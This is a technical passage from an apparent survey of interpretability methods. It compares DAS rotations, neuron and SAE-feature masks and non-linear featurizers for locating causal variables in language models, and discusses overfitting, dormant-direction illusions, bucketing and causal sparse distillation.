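| Mask over neurons | 2,304 yes-or-no choices |
| Mask over 16,000 dictionary features | 16,000 yes-or-no choices |
| One direction | 2,303 numbers |
| 16 directions | 36,608 numbers |
| 32 directions | 72,704 numbers |
| 1,152 directions | 1,327,104 numbers |

*MIB*'s colour questions provide only 110 training examples, which make about 300 pairs. By this count, a rotation has far more room to overfit than a mask over neurons, but the mask could overfit too. When the variable is the answer's position, the predicted label for each pair is one of four letters, so it carries at most two bits, or about 600 bits for all the pairs. The neuron mask has 2,304 bits to set, so counting alone can't rule out a mask that fits every pair by accident.

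The counts don't show which method overfits more, because many settings have the same effect on the output. A dictionary feature that is inactive in every training pair adds a choice to the mask but doesn't help it fit the training data. A rotation's parameters are also constrained, because it must apply the same directions to every pair and can only copy values from the source.

The formula also doesn't measure how much information a swap transfers. The number of free parameters peaks when the subspace takes up half the vector and falls to 0 when $k = d$. The full-vector swap therefore has no parameters to fit, even though it transfers the source's whole answer.

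Training also explores only some of the possible settings. Mueller and colleagues trained their baselines only briefly on the colour questions, so the starting point of the search may matter as much as the number of parameters. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) trains eight directions in Llama-3.1 8B, or 32,704 free parameters, on 3,584 pairs. It starts the search among the principal components that explain at least 90% of the variance. This is meant to stabilise training, but it may also steer the search away from directions along which the hidden vectors barely vary.

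Differences in score between familiar and new inputs are more informative about overfitting than parameter counts. In RAVEL, the multi-task rotation scored 5.5 points lower on new entities than on new prompts, whereas the multi-task mask scored 0.2 points lower. The rotation seems to depend more on the entities it was trained on, but it still scored higher than the mask on new ones. The two splits may differ in difficulty for other reasons, so the 5.5-point difference is only a rough measure of overfitting.

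A low score on new pairs doesn't prove overfitting, however. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* trained subspaces for the carry, each with about 4.2 million free parameters, on 1,024 pairs. It used 256 further pairs to choose the best of three training runs. The chosen interventions scored 3.1% and 9.4% on those pairs in the two versions of the model, and the held-out scores were similarly low. Overfitting could explain this, but so could a site that doesn't hold the carry in any linear form. High accuracy on the training pairs would point to overfitting, while low accuracy would mean that the search never found a working subspace.

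### Why a flexible enough map always succeeds

Sutter and colleagues prove that, with no limit on the map, any algorithm that solves a task matches any network that solves it. The match is perfect, with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%. The proof has five premises:

1. **Countable inputs.** It is possible to list all the inputs one after another, as it is for texts made of tokens.
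2. **Input-injectivity.** Two different inputs never produce the same hidden state at any layer. Each layer therefore keeps enough information to identify the input. In a transformer, the hidden state here means the vectors at all token positions together.
3. **Output-surjectivity.** At every layer, and for every possible answer, there is some hidden state from which the later layers give that answer as their clear first choice. It doesn't have to be a state that any input produces.
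4. **Enough room.** The network has a neuron for each causal variable, in layers that follow the order of the algorithm, and at least one spare neuron in each layer.
5. **Correct answers.** The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights and unlimited numerical precision satisfies the second premise with probability 1. In their trained equality network, they found no two identical hidden states among 1,280,000 random inputs. The third premise can fail in theory, because a language model's last hidden vector has fewer dimensions than there are tokens to predict, but earlier work suggests that models can still produce nearly all tokens in practice.

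The proof builds a suitable featurizer $F$ layer by layer. For a single swap of the carry, the main idea is as follows:

1. $F$ turns each hidden state that the network can produce into a list of numbers, chosen so that every number on the list identifies that state by itself. The coordinate assigned to the carry therefore identifies the whole input, including its carry.
2. Copying this coordinate from 30 + 47 into the list for 17 + 25 gives a mixed list. One number identifies the source, and the others identify the base. No input produces this list by itself.
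3. The mixed list identifies both inputs, so it determines the predicted answer, 32. The inverse $F^{-1}$ can send the mixed list to any hidden state not yet in use, so the proof picks one from which the network answers 32.

Output-surjectivity guarantees that such a state exists. A small enough change to it leaves the answer the same, so infinitely many nearby states also produce that answer, enough to give every mixed list its own state. The intervention then succeeds on every pair, but only because $F$ contains a table of the right answers. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting. Their theorem doesn't show that training could find such a map or that a learned map would work on new inputs.

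A rotation can't carry out the third step, because it has to send the mixed list to $h_b + WW^{\top}(h_s-h_b)$ with the same $W$ for every pair. Once training has set the $k(d-k)$ free parameters, the result of every swap is fixed, so the researcher can't choose a convenient hidden state for each pair. The proof therefore doesn't cover DAS, though a rotation could still succeed by accident, especially on a small set of pairs.

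### Non-linear maps on untrained networks

To see whether training can find such maps, Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of featurizer. The identity map leaves the neurons as they are, and a greedy search adds one neuron at a time to the set for each variable. The linear map is an orthogonal matrix, as in DAS. The non-linear map is a reversible network, which splits the vector in two and repeatedly adds a function of each half to the other half. Subtracting the same amounts in reverse order recovers the original vector exactly.

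On the trained equality network, the non-linear map found the two equality variables almost perfectly at all three layers. It also reached more than 80% on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing about equality. The objects in this task are random vectors, so the test objects were new and the map can't have succeeded by memorising particular objects. It must itself have learned much of the comparison.

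The language-model experiments tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on indirect object identification. The causal variable records which of the two people in the sentence is the giver, and changing it should change the answer to the other name. The researchers trained each map on a million interventions at the middle layer and swapped half of the features.

With the non-linear map, IIA was 100% on randomly initialised models of every size. The 31-million and 70-million-parameter models never learn the task, yet their IIA was still high after full training, though lower than before training. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it does not cover these cases.

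The test sentences were new, but their names could also appear in the training sentences. When the researchers used separate names for training and testing, even complex maps failed on the randomly initialised 410-million-parameter model. The original 100% therefore seems to have depended on learning about particular names. On the trained model, the non-linear map still worked perfectly with new names, so memorised names can't explain that result. But it remains unclear whether the network had computed the variable at that layer or the map computed it from other information in the network.

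### What linear maps did

The linear results matter more for DAS, and they are less troubling. On the equality task, the linear map did substantially worse at the third layer than at earlier ones, while the non-linear map did well at every layer. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the linear map's IIA roughly followed the model's own accuracy on the task and came close to 100% only at the end of training. The linear map still did reasonably well on the trained model when it was trained and tested on different names.

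The most direct test used networks whose algorithm the researchers had chosen. The networks compare three pairs of objects. Let $P$, $Q$ and $R$ be true if the first, second and third pair match, respectively. The correct answer is "($P$ and $Q$) or ($Q$ and $R$)", which is equivalent to "$Q$ and ($P$ or $R$)". Two high-level causal models therefore give the same answers but have different intermediate variables. The first computes "$P$ and $Q$" and "$Q$ and $R$", and the second computes "$Q$" and "$P$ or $R$". Sutter and colleagues trained one set of networks to hold the first model's variables in the second layer and another set to hold the second model's variables there. They then tested both causal models as hypotheses about each set.

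| Variables the network was trained to hold | Variables tested | Linear map | Non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| $P$ and $Q$; $Q$ and $R$ | The same | 1.00 | About 1.00 |
| $P$ and $Q$; $Q$ and $R$ | $Q$; $P$ or $R$ | About 0.75 | About 1.00 |
| $Q$; $P$ or $R$ | The same | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| $Q$; $P$ or $R$ | $P$ and $Q$; $Q$ and $R$ | About 0.65 | 1.00 |

Of the two maps, only the linear one separates the right hypothesis from the wrong one. A layer that held only "$P$ and $Q$" and "$Q$ and $R$" would lose the value of $Q$ whenever both conjunctions were false. The non-linear map's near-perfect score for $Q$ must therefore come from traces of the input that remain in the layer.

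Even with a linear map, the wrong hypothesis had an IIA of 0.65 to 0.75. Half of the interventions in this experiment should leave the answer unchanged, so swapping nothing would score about 0.5. So an IIA of 0.75 can look like partial success even when the network was trained to use different variables.

Sutter and colleagues found that the linear map's IIA was sometimes higher than the Pythia model's own accuracy, which suggests that a linear map too may learn part of the task. However, the rotation that Wu and colleagues learned on an untrained LLaMA model failed every transfer test.

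### Replies and remedies

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) accept the theorem and compare it with older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that almost any physical system implements any computation if implementation is defined loosely enough. They are willing to keep a loose definition, because the existence of a map that gives perfect control over a network is a fact about that network. But they deny that every such map helps explain what the network does.

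One of their examples is a circuit for the equality task that computes whether the left pair matches and separately computes the final answer from all four objects. It never compares the right pair by itself. An invertible map can still create the variable "the right pair matches", because this is true exactly when the final answer agrees with the left comparison. Interventions on this variable work perfectly, although no part of the circuit stores it. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that exact agreement under interventions doesn't establish where a network represents each variable.

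Geiger, Harding and Icard say that a good explanation should predict what the network will do in new situations, such as on variants of the task or after further training. They warn that both DAS and masks may overfit by finding a variable that exists only for the narrow range of inputs used in the search. They cite work in which variables located with linear maps helped predict a model's behaviour on changed versions of a task, such as one with prices in Turkish lira instead of dollars.

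This reply depends on maps generalising beyond new inputs of the same kind, because Sutter and colleagues' non-linear maps worked on new objects in untrained equality networks. Changing the task is a harder test, since a map that has learned one rule for one kind of input may not handle another.

#### Limiting the map

The simplest remedy is to allow only simple maps. DAS allows rotations, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines representations with linear maps that can't lengthen any vector, which prevents a map from amplifying a weak signal. A mask over the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) uses a non-linear encoder, but the encoder can't adapt to the predicted answers.

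Requiring the map to be linear makes the test stricter, but researchers will then miss variables that the network stores non-linearly, so a failed search may only mean that the variable isn't linear. If the map can be non-linear, a successful search may mean nothing. Sutter and colleagues call this the *non-linear representation dilemma*. Geiger, Harding and Icard point to small recurrent networks that store sequences of symbols non-linearly, but in 2025 they knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores this way.

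#### Accuracy against complexity

Researchers can also test several maps and report how complex a map must be to work. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, a reversible network with eight layers gave nearly perfect IIA before training and throughout it. Reversible networks with one or two layers reached 100% only later in training, and the linear map came close only at the end. The variable becomes easier to extract as the model learns the task, which a single score from the eight-layer map would not show.

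For DAS, the number of directions can measure the map's complexity. But there is no agreed rule for how much added accuracy justifies a more complex map. Sutter and colleagues note that the same trade-off arose in research on probes and was never resolved. They find the linear results for Pythia intuitively more convincing, but say they can't justify this preference formally.

#### Untrained networks and new entities

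Running the whole search on an untrained network measures how well the map can score when there is no learned mechanism to find. If that score is high, a similar score on the trained network is weak evidence that the network computes the variable. A low score is less conclusive, because training may arrange the network's information in a way that makes it easier for a map to compute the variable, even if the network doesn't.

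Testing on new entities and prompts reveals maps that work only for those seen in training, as it did in the experiment with separate names. *Arithmetic in the Wild* draws its training and test pairs at random from the same prompts about months, weekdays, hours and sums. There are only seven weekdays, so new pairs are unlikely to contain a weekday that was absent from training.

#### What the comparisons of masks and rotations used

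The main comparisons guard against overfitting mostly by limiting the map. RAVEL, the *MIB* baselines, and Chaudhary and Geiger's study of GPT-2 small all use rotations and masks over fixed features. The 2025 shared task relaxed this limit by accepting non-linear featurizers, but Arad and colleagues report no scores for these featurizers on untrained networks.

RAVEL also holds out entities and templates, and *MIB* holds out names for indirect object identification, but Chaudhary and Geiger held out no cities. Mueller and colleagues fixed the subspace sizes, so each variable has a single score rather than a curve of accuracy against complexity.

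The results on untrained networks come from studies of rotations and non-linear maps. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Sutter and colleagues trained a mask over neurons or dictionary features on an untrained network, so their results don't show whether a mask would be less likely to succeed by accident on one.

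## Whether a successful intervention is faithful

A high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on held-out pairs makes it unlikely that a mask or rotation has memorised its training data. But even when the map is too simple to compute the variable itself, a high score doesn't show that the network reaches the answer in its usual way. A swap can combine parts of two hidden vectors into a vector that no input produces, and later layers may then perform a computation they never perform on real inputs. IIA is also an average, so a hypothesis can be right for some inputs and wrong for others.

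### A swap through a dormant direction

Replacing the base activation's component along a direction with the source's changes the output only if the two differ along that direction and later layers use it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) points out that a direction can meet these two conditions through unrelated components. A *disconnected* component varies with the causal variable, but later layers don't use it, while a *dormant* component can affect the output but has the same value on all the task's inputs.

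Suppose a hidden vector has two coordinates, $h = (n, r)$, and the output depends only on $r$. The coordinate $r$ is 0 on every input, while $n$ is −1 on the base input and +1 on the source input.

| What is swapped | Resulting vector | Value of $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| $n$ | $(1,0)$ | 0 |
| $r$ | $(-1,0)$ | 0 |
| Both | $(1,0)$ | 0 |
| Direction $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ | $(0,1)$ | 1 |

The difference between source and base, $(2,0)$, has component $\sqrt{2}$ along the learned direction, so the swap adds $(1,1)$ to the base. The output then changes through $r$, which never carried the variable. The same happens on new pairs, so testing on held-out data can't reveal the problem.

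A mask over $n$ and $r$ can't do this, because it can only give $r$ its base value, its source value or a blend of the two, and all of these are 0. But a mask can do it if its dictionary contains features along $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$. Both features are −0.71 on the base and 0.71 on the source, and swapping only the first sets $(n,r)$ to $(0,1)$. The features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can't be negative, so the first might be 0 on the base and 0.71 on the source. Swapping it would then raise $r$ to 0.5. An SAE could learn such a feature if $n$ and $r$ often rise together in general text, even though $r$ stays constant on the task.

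A mask over neurons is safe only if the neurons line up with $n$ and $r$. Suppose two neurons always have equal values, and later layers read only the difference between them. With $(-1,-1)$ as the base and $(1,1)$ as the source, swapping the first neuron gives $(1,-1)$, so the difference becomes 2 instead of 0. This is the same example in rotated coordinates. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) points out that swapping single neurons is a special case of swapping subspaces. DAS can construct a harmful direction even when none of the individual neurons provides one, which a mask cannot do.

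*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) suggests choosing subspaces that carry little information about each other. In the example, the features along $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ always have the same value, so they would fail this criterion.

### Name positions in GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues looked for such directions in indirect object identification, where GPT-2 small has to pick the name that appears only once. An earlier study found that four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 add information about whether the repeated name came first or second to the last token's hidden vector. Heads in layers 9 to 11 use this information to copy the other name. The MLP block in layer 8 lies between the two groups but seemed to contribute little.

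The researchers used DAS to learn one direction in the 3,072 numbers inside that MLP block and another in the hidden vector after layer 8. The block's output has only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions inside it have no effect on later layers. This let them split the learned direction into a part that later layers read and a part that does not affect them. In the hidden vector, every direction is read by at least one later head, so they counted a part as read if the three main name-copying heads use it.

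The base and source inputs differed only in the order of the names, and a successful swap should make the network output the repeated name. The table shows the percentage by which each swap reduced the logit difference in favour of the correct name. A value above 100% means that the difference favoured the repeated name on average after the swap. The figures in brackets show how often the answer changed to the repeated name.

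| What is swapped | Inside the MLP block | Hidden vector |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% (0.0%) | 123.6% (54.8%) |
| Learned direction | 46.7% (4.2%) | 140.7% (74.8%) |
| Its read part | 13.5% (0.2%) | 127.5% (63.1%) |
| Its ignored part | 0% (0.0%) | 13.9% (0.4%) |

The MLP block shows the same pattern as the two-dimensional example. Swapping only the learned direction removes almost half of the preference, but swapping the whole block slightly strengthens it. Most of the direction's effect also disappears without its ignored part, although that part has no effect by itself.

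Two further checks support this conclusion. The ignored part separated the two name orders much more clearly than the read part. The block's output normally hardly varied along the direction that the name-copying heads read, but it varied strongly along that direction after the swap. The test sentences used a new template and new names, objects and places, so overfitting to particular sentences doesn't explain the result.

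Using 100 directions didn't solve the problem. They removed 62% of the preference and changed 13% of answers, but these figures fell to 17% and 2% when the researchers swapped the read and ignored parts as separate directions. DAS found a stronger direction when the researchers replaced the block's weights with random ones. The result seems to depend on the block's position between heads that write a signal and heads that read it, rather than on anything the block has learned.

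#### A direction that passed the tests

The direction in the hidden vector, by contrast, kept most of its effect without the ignored part. Its cosine similarity with the direction that most shifts the name-copying heads' attention was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Only the four heads known to write the position signal wrote different values along the learned direction for the two name orders. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend running DAS on the hidden vector, through which all information at a token must pass, and checking which components write to and read from the learned direction.

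Even this direction had a larger effect than swapping the whole hidden vector. *Whose Effect Is It?* shows that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect on the output. In the two-dimensional example, swapping along $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$ lowers $r$ by 1, which cancels the increase from the other direction.

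The excess can also appear where the variable does affect the output. If the output were $n + r$, swapping $n$ would raise it by 2, but swapping along a direction between $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ would raise it by about 2.4. Cross-entropy training rewards the larger effect. In the study's tests on fourteen models, most of the excess disappeared when DAS was trained to match the effect that the network itself produces.

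### Factual recall

In a larger model, GPT2-XL, Makelov and colleagues took 40 pairs of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. For each pair, they used DAS to learn one direction inside an MLP block, so that swapping activations along it would change the first answer to the second. These swaps often succeeded, but they failed without the ignored part of the direction. Swapping the entire block's activations also had almost no effect.

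The result is also relevant to ROME, a method that edits a fact by making a small change to an MLP block's output weights. In layers 20 to 35, the researchers closely imitated ROME's edits by intervening on one direction, and this intervention also stopped working without the ignored part. This could explain an earlier finding that ROME can change a fact by editing a layer that doesn't seem to store it. A successful edit therefore doesn't show where the fact is stored.

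### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" for these directions. They argue that the directions reflect how networks represent information, and that the test used to detect them can reject a good explanation.

Their example is a small network from the original paper. It turns an input $x$ into $h = (x, 0, x)$ and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. Makelov and colleagues regard $h_3$ as the faithful direction and $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ as the illusory one, although swapping along either gives the source's output. The read part of the $h_3$ direction is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Wu and colleagues calculate that swapping along it keeps only 20% of the effect, so the test would reject the faithful direction.

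The 20% figure depends on leaving the read part at its shorter length. If the read part is scaled to length 1, as a swap along a direction requires, it keeps the whole effect. But the illusory direction has the same read part after scaling, so it passes too. Without scaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of the effect, more than the faithful one. Neither version of the test can separate the two directions in this network, which supports the objection but not the 20% figure. The MLP block in GPT-2 small is a clearer case, because swapping all of it has almost no effect.

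Wu and colleagues also argue that overlap with ignored dimensions is normal. Inputs make hidden vectors vary along certain directions, which need not be perpendicular to the dimensions that later weights ignore. A faithful direction can therefore have a component in those dimensions. This is a good reason not to treat such a component as proof of an illusion, but it doesn't explain why the effect in the MLP block depends on that component.

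They consider the MLP block intervention a failure to find anything, since it changes only 4.2% of answers and GPT-2 small gets about 92% of the questions right. They also object to measuring the share of the preference removed. If the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, this measure is about 50% although the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues respond that several components usually share a signal, so removing half the preference through one component matters. In their data, the correct name starts about 33 times as likely as the other name. Removing 46.7% of the average logit difference would reduce this to about 6.5 times, a much larger change than in the objection's example.

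Wu and colleagues also don't accept differences in activity as evidence of cause. A component's activity can differ clearly between the two name orders without affecting the answer, as probing studies also show. But comparing swaps with and without the ignored part doesn't rely on such differences.

Their objection to the factual-recall experiment is stronger. Each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so it could succeed by always producing the source's answer, and it might not work for any other fact. The experiment shows that such directions exist, but not that DAS would find them when trained properly on many facts.

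Finally, they argue that a network can have more than one correct description. In rotated coordinates, the small network copies $x$ along the supposedly illusory direction and reads it from there. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this but note that a similar rotation in GPT-2 small would have to mix activations inside an MLP block with information that bypasses it. They think the boundaries between components matter because attention heads and MLP blocks seem to do different jobs.

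The two groups largely agree on the measurements. Wu and colleagues repeated the name-position experiment and got an IIA of 70% for the hidden vector after layer 8 and 4% for the MLP block. The groups disagree about whether an explanation has to respect the boundaries between components, and about how often DAS would mislead a researcher who trains and tests it on varied data.

### Hidden pathways with a known answer

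To measure how often DAS is misled, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, built dormant pathways into four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stay inactive on every test prompt, so the models' normal answers don't change. Switching them off after a successful swap shows whether the success depended on them.

In one task, the model chooses "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that". Dormant pathways that produced unusual activity in individual neurons supplied most of the margin in 81 to 100% of DAS's successes. On subject-verb agreement, the share was 0.2 to 7% in GPT-2 small but 47 to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. All of these swaps were made in the hidden vector, so following the advice to run DAS there doesn't rule out dormant pathways in later layers.

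DAS used the pathways less when each neuron stayed within its normal range and only the combination of values was unusual. In these cases, the pathways supplied most of the margin in 6 to 25% of successful interventions on the pronoun task.

Experiments with planted pathways don't show whether real networks contain pathways that DAS can exploit. To study unmodified models, Liu and Chen reran successful swaps while keeping later MLP neurons within the ranges they have on ordinary inputs with the same answer. This removed more than a typical decision margin in at most 0.8% of successful full-vector, difference-in-means and DAS swaps. On planted pathways, the same check detected 80 to 94% of the wrong-mechanism successes that involved unusual values of individual neurons, but at most 2.6% of those that involved unusual combinations of values. The low figure for unmodified models is therefore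 reassuring only about successes that involve unusual individual values.

The check did find suspicious results for one type of search, in which DAS was barred from its original direction and from one or four of the main principal components. About 30% of this search's successes on agreement in Qwen2.5-7B depended on activity outside the normal range.

Checking whether the swapped hidden vector looks normal is a poor test of faithfulness, because on the pronoun task, successes through planted pathways were closer to natural hidden vectors than genuine successes were. Penalizing unusual activity in later layers worked better. On the same task in GPT-2 small, the penalty cut the share of successes that relied mainly on the more visible pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while DAS's success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%.

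Neither Liu and Chen nor Makelov and colleagues trained a mask, so their results don't show how often ready-made features avoid the problem.

### Hypotheses that hold for only some inputs

A swap can also use the network's normal mechanism but support the wrong hypothesis. Li and colleagues look for this by *bucketing*, which groups inputs by whether their values can be exchanged:

1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly, and find a candidate subspace or site for the causal variable.
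2. Swap every pair of inputs in both directions, and link the pair if both swaps give the predicted answers.
3. Search for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs have a link, remove it, and repeat if necessary.
4. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

The second step takes a lot of computation, because 512 inputs require about 262,000 swaps. Finding the largest fully linked group is also computationally hard, so the third step uses an approximate search that starts from the ten inputs with the most links.

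In their logic task, "(A and B) or C", swaps along the direction with an IIA of about 0.78 worked within two groups of inputs, one with "A and B" false and the other with it true, but often failed between them. A direction that holds only C would produce this result:

| "A and B" in the base | "A and B" in the source | Predicted output | Output after swapping only C |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | False | The source's C | The source's C |
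| True | True | True | True |
| False | True | True | The source's C |
| True | False | The source's C | True |

The last two rows fail whenever C is false in the source. If A, B and C are each true half the time, "A and B" differs between the inputs in 3/8 of pairs, and half of those swaps fail. The expected IIA is 1 − 3/16, or about 0.81, close to the measured value. A separate search also found C at this site.

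Li and colleagues then added "A and B" to the high-level causal model as a separate variable. DAS located it almost perfectly at one site and less accurately at an earlier one. Bucketing the inputs at the earlier site separated them by the value of A. Repeating the method recovered the formula's steps from a hypothesis that contained only the answer. It also distinguished this formula from "(A or C) and (B or C)", which always gives the same answer.

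The method also worked on a pretrained model, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct. Each prompt listed ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer", then asked who had filled one of the containers. The hypothesis was that the model finds the position of the relevant statement and uses it to retrieve the name. Only 24% of input pairs had a link. The well-explained group was mainly questions about the first three statements and the last one, while the hypothesis failed for those in the middle. Selecting inputs by statement position gave an IIA of 90%, and selecting them with a classifier trained on SAE features raised it to 98%.

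But high accuracy within a group can be trivial. In the logic task, the answer is always "true" when "A and B" is true, so a swap that did nothing would pass every test in that group. The same problem affects a test on facts about cities in Llama-3.1 8B. Multi-task DAS had an IIA of only 14.3% for a city's language, but bucketing found groups of mainly English-speaking and mainly Spanish-speaking cities with an IIA of about 98%. Swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should change nothing. The 2021 rule requires a group to contain at least one pair whose output should change, which would exclude a group with only one language.

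Bucketing also can't detect a dormant pathway that works for every pair, because it would link all the inputs into a single group.

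## How much of a learned subspace dictionary features recover

The axes of a subspace found by DAS have no individual meaning, but researchers can study dictionary features one by one. They can therefore use DAS to find a subspace for the causal variable, then test whether a few SAE features at the same site can reproduce the subspace's effect.

If dictionary features can recover a learned subspace, the researcher has a short list of features to study. If they can't, the subspace may still hold the variable, but the SAE may not have learned suitable features for it.

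### Supervised dictionaries

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, made an early comparison of this kind, using indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Their reference was a *supervised dictionary* instead of a DAS subspace. It has one feature for each value of three attributes: the repeated name, the other name, and which of the two comes first. The feature for a value $v$ is the average activation over prompts with that value, minus the average over all prompts:

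$$u_v = \mu_v - \mu.$$

The researchers changed an attribute from $v$ to $v'$ by subtracting $u_v$ from the activation and adding $u_{v'}$. They compared each edit with a full swap, which copies the complete activations from a prompt that differs only in that attribute. The edit gave the same next word as the full swap in more than 80% of cases for both the order of the names and the name that appears once. The test was less informative for the repeated name, because the network's unedited answer already matched the result of most full swaps.

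To edit an activation with an SAE, the researchers searched for a few features to remove or add that would bring it as close as possible to the activation from the other prompt. They ran this search separately for every prompt, which gives the SAE more freedom than a mask that must use the same features for all pairs.

With SAEs trained on the task's own sentences, editing two to six features could change the order of the names, and edits could also change the name slightly. With SAEs trained on general web text, edits often needed 32 features or more. Some of those edits removed nearly everything the SAE reconstructed, so they came close to replacing the whole activation.

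Makelov and colleagues also trained SAEs on the task with fixed, random decoder directions. These did much worse than ordinary SAEs trained on the task, but about as well as SAEs trained on general text. The researchers did not tune their SAEs exhaustively, so better training might have narrowed the gap to the supervised dictionary.

### Causal sparse distillation

Two companion papers from 2026, *A Benchmarked Diagnostic for Sparse Decomposability of Dense Causal Subspaces* and *Geometry, Not Scale Alone, Predicts Sparse Recovery of Causal Subspaces*, measure how well dictionary features can replace a DAS subspace. Their method is *causal sparse distillation* (CSD). In distillation, a "student" learns to imitate a "teacher":

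1. The teacher is a DAS subspace whose swaps already work well.
2. The student intervenes at the same site through an existing SAE, which stays unchanged.
3. Training makes the student's intervention match the teacher's while using only a small number $K$ of dictionary features.
4. The recovery score compares the two:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\mathrm{IIA}_{\text{student}}}{\mathrm{IIA}_{\text{teacher}}}.$$

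If the teacher has an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 0.90 and the student has 0.72, recovery is 0.80.

The student can move the hidden vector only along the decoder directions of its $K$ features. Suppose the teacher changes the vector by 1 along some direction, and the closest decoder direction has a cosine of 0.8 with it. To match that change along the teacher's direction, the student has to move the vector by 1.25 along the decoder direction, which also moves it by 0.75 at right angles to the teacher's direction. This extra movement may affect other variables unless another feature cancels it.

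#### A test with known answers

The first paper tests CSD in 16 synthetic settings with known true features. The difficult cases include distractors, features that correlate with the true ones but don't belong to the answer. CSD with an L1 penalty, which favours using few features, found exactly the right set, with an F1 score of 1.00. Differential binary masking (DBM) and the difference in means both failed.

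A likely reason is that neither of those methods has to exclude a distractor. Suppose a feature is usually active when there is a carry, but later layers don't use it. Its average value differs between inputs with and without a carry, so the difference in means includes it, and DBM without a sparsity penalty may include it too. CSD's L1 penalty favors excluding it.

The synthetic test shows that CSD can select the right features when the dictionary contains them, but an SAE for a real language model may not contain them.

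#### What predicted recovery

The researchers could predict recovery in Gemma and Qwen models from two properties of the SAE's decoder, which they calculated before running CSD. The first is the cosine between the teacher's subspace and the subspace spanned by the top $K$ decoder directions. The second is the decoder's *stable rank*, which measures how evenly a set of directions spreads over different dimensions:

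$$\frac{\lVert D \rVert_F^2}{\lVert D \rVert_2^2}.$$

The stable rank of the matrix $D$, whose columns are the directions, is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. It is 8 for eight perpendicular directions of equal length and 1 for eight copies of one direction.

To test the prediction, the researchers left out one combination of model, site and dictionary at a time and predicted its recovery from the others. Predictions from the two statistics together had an $R^2$ of 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 0.95). When the researchers left out all the combinations from one model at a time, $R^2$ was still 0.80.

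Predictions from model size alone had an $R^2$ of −2.00, so their squared errors were about three times as large as those from predicting the average. Some sites in larger models had high recovery, but at one site in a 27-billion-parameter model, a small set of dictionary features could not reproduce a successful DAS swap.

### Random-feature controls

A high recovery score doesn't show that the student found meaningful features. The two papers therefore repeat the measurement with the same number of dictionary features chosen at random. The possible outcomes support different conclusions:

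| Selected features | Random features | Conclusion | Where it occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the DAS swap | Do clearly worse | The selection matters | Multiple choice, at sites where DAS worked |
| Reproduce the DAS swap | Do about as well | The score says nothing about which features matter | Facts about cities |
| Fail to reproduce it | – | A few features from this SAE are not enough | One site in the 27-billion-parameter model |

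On multiple choice, recovery is therefore evidence that the selected features hold some of the information in the DAS subspace. On facts about cities, the selected features were no better than a random set, and someone who looked only at the recovery score could interpret them in detail without realizing this.

The scoring of the city test may contribute to this result. In *MIB*, half of the city questions ask about an attribute that should stay the same, so a student that swapped nothing would already have a recovery of at least 0.59 for the continent at Gemma-2's best layer, compared with 0.35 for the position of the right answer. But a high baseline can't by itself explain why a random set of features would have a recovery close to 1. A recovery that high would suggest that many different sets of features can carry the attribute.

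#### Matching the strength of an intervention

Random features may also do worse simply because swapping them changes the network less. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) controls for this by weakening the intervention on a selected group of features until it changes the output distribution as much as an intervention on six random features does. It measures the change by the KL divergence between the output distributions before and after the intervention.

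At equal strength, the selected group changed the score of interest by an average of 0.730 logits, compared with 0.098 for the random group. This supports the selected group, but only for very weak interventions and a single random group. The search found a match for 25 of the 34 inputs, and it matched both inputs in only nine of the 17 pairs.

Another study, *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal* by Fujisawa and Kondo, compared Qwen3-4B with a version fine-tuned on mathematics. It used a crosscoder, which learns one dictionary from the hidden vectors of both models. Features specific to one of the two models reappeared when training started from a different random seed. But in 100 paired tests, the effect of switching these features off was not detectably more specific to the task than the effect of a random change of the same size. Reproducibility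 therefore does not show that the network uses a feature for the task.

### Why a few features may not be enough

#### Splitting a subspace into slices

A standard SAE gives each feature a single direction, but some variables occupy several dimensions. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) shows that Mistral-7B arranges the months in a ring. DAS could use two directions to copy any position on a flat ring. If only one dictionary feature for the months can be active at a time, each can cover only a short arc, so the SAE needs many features.

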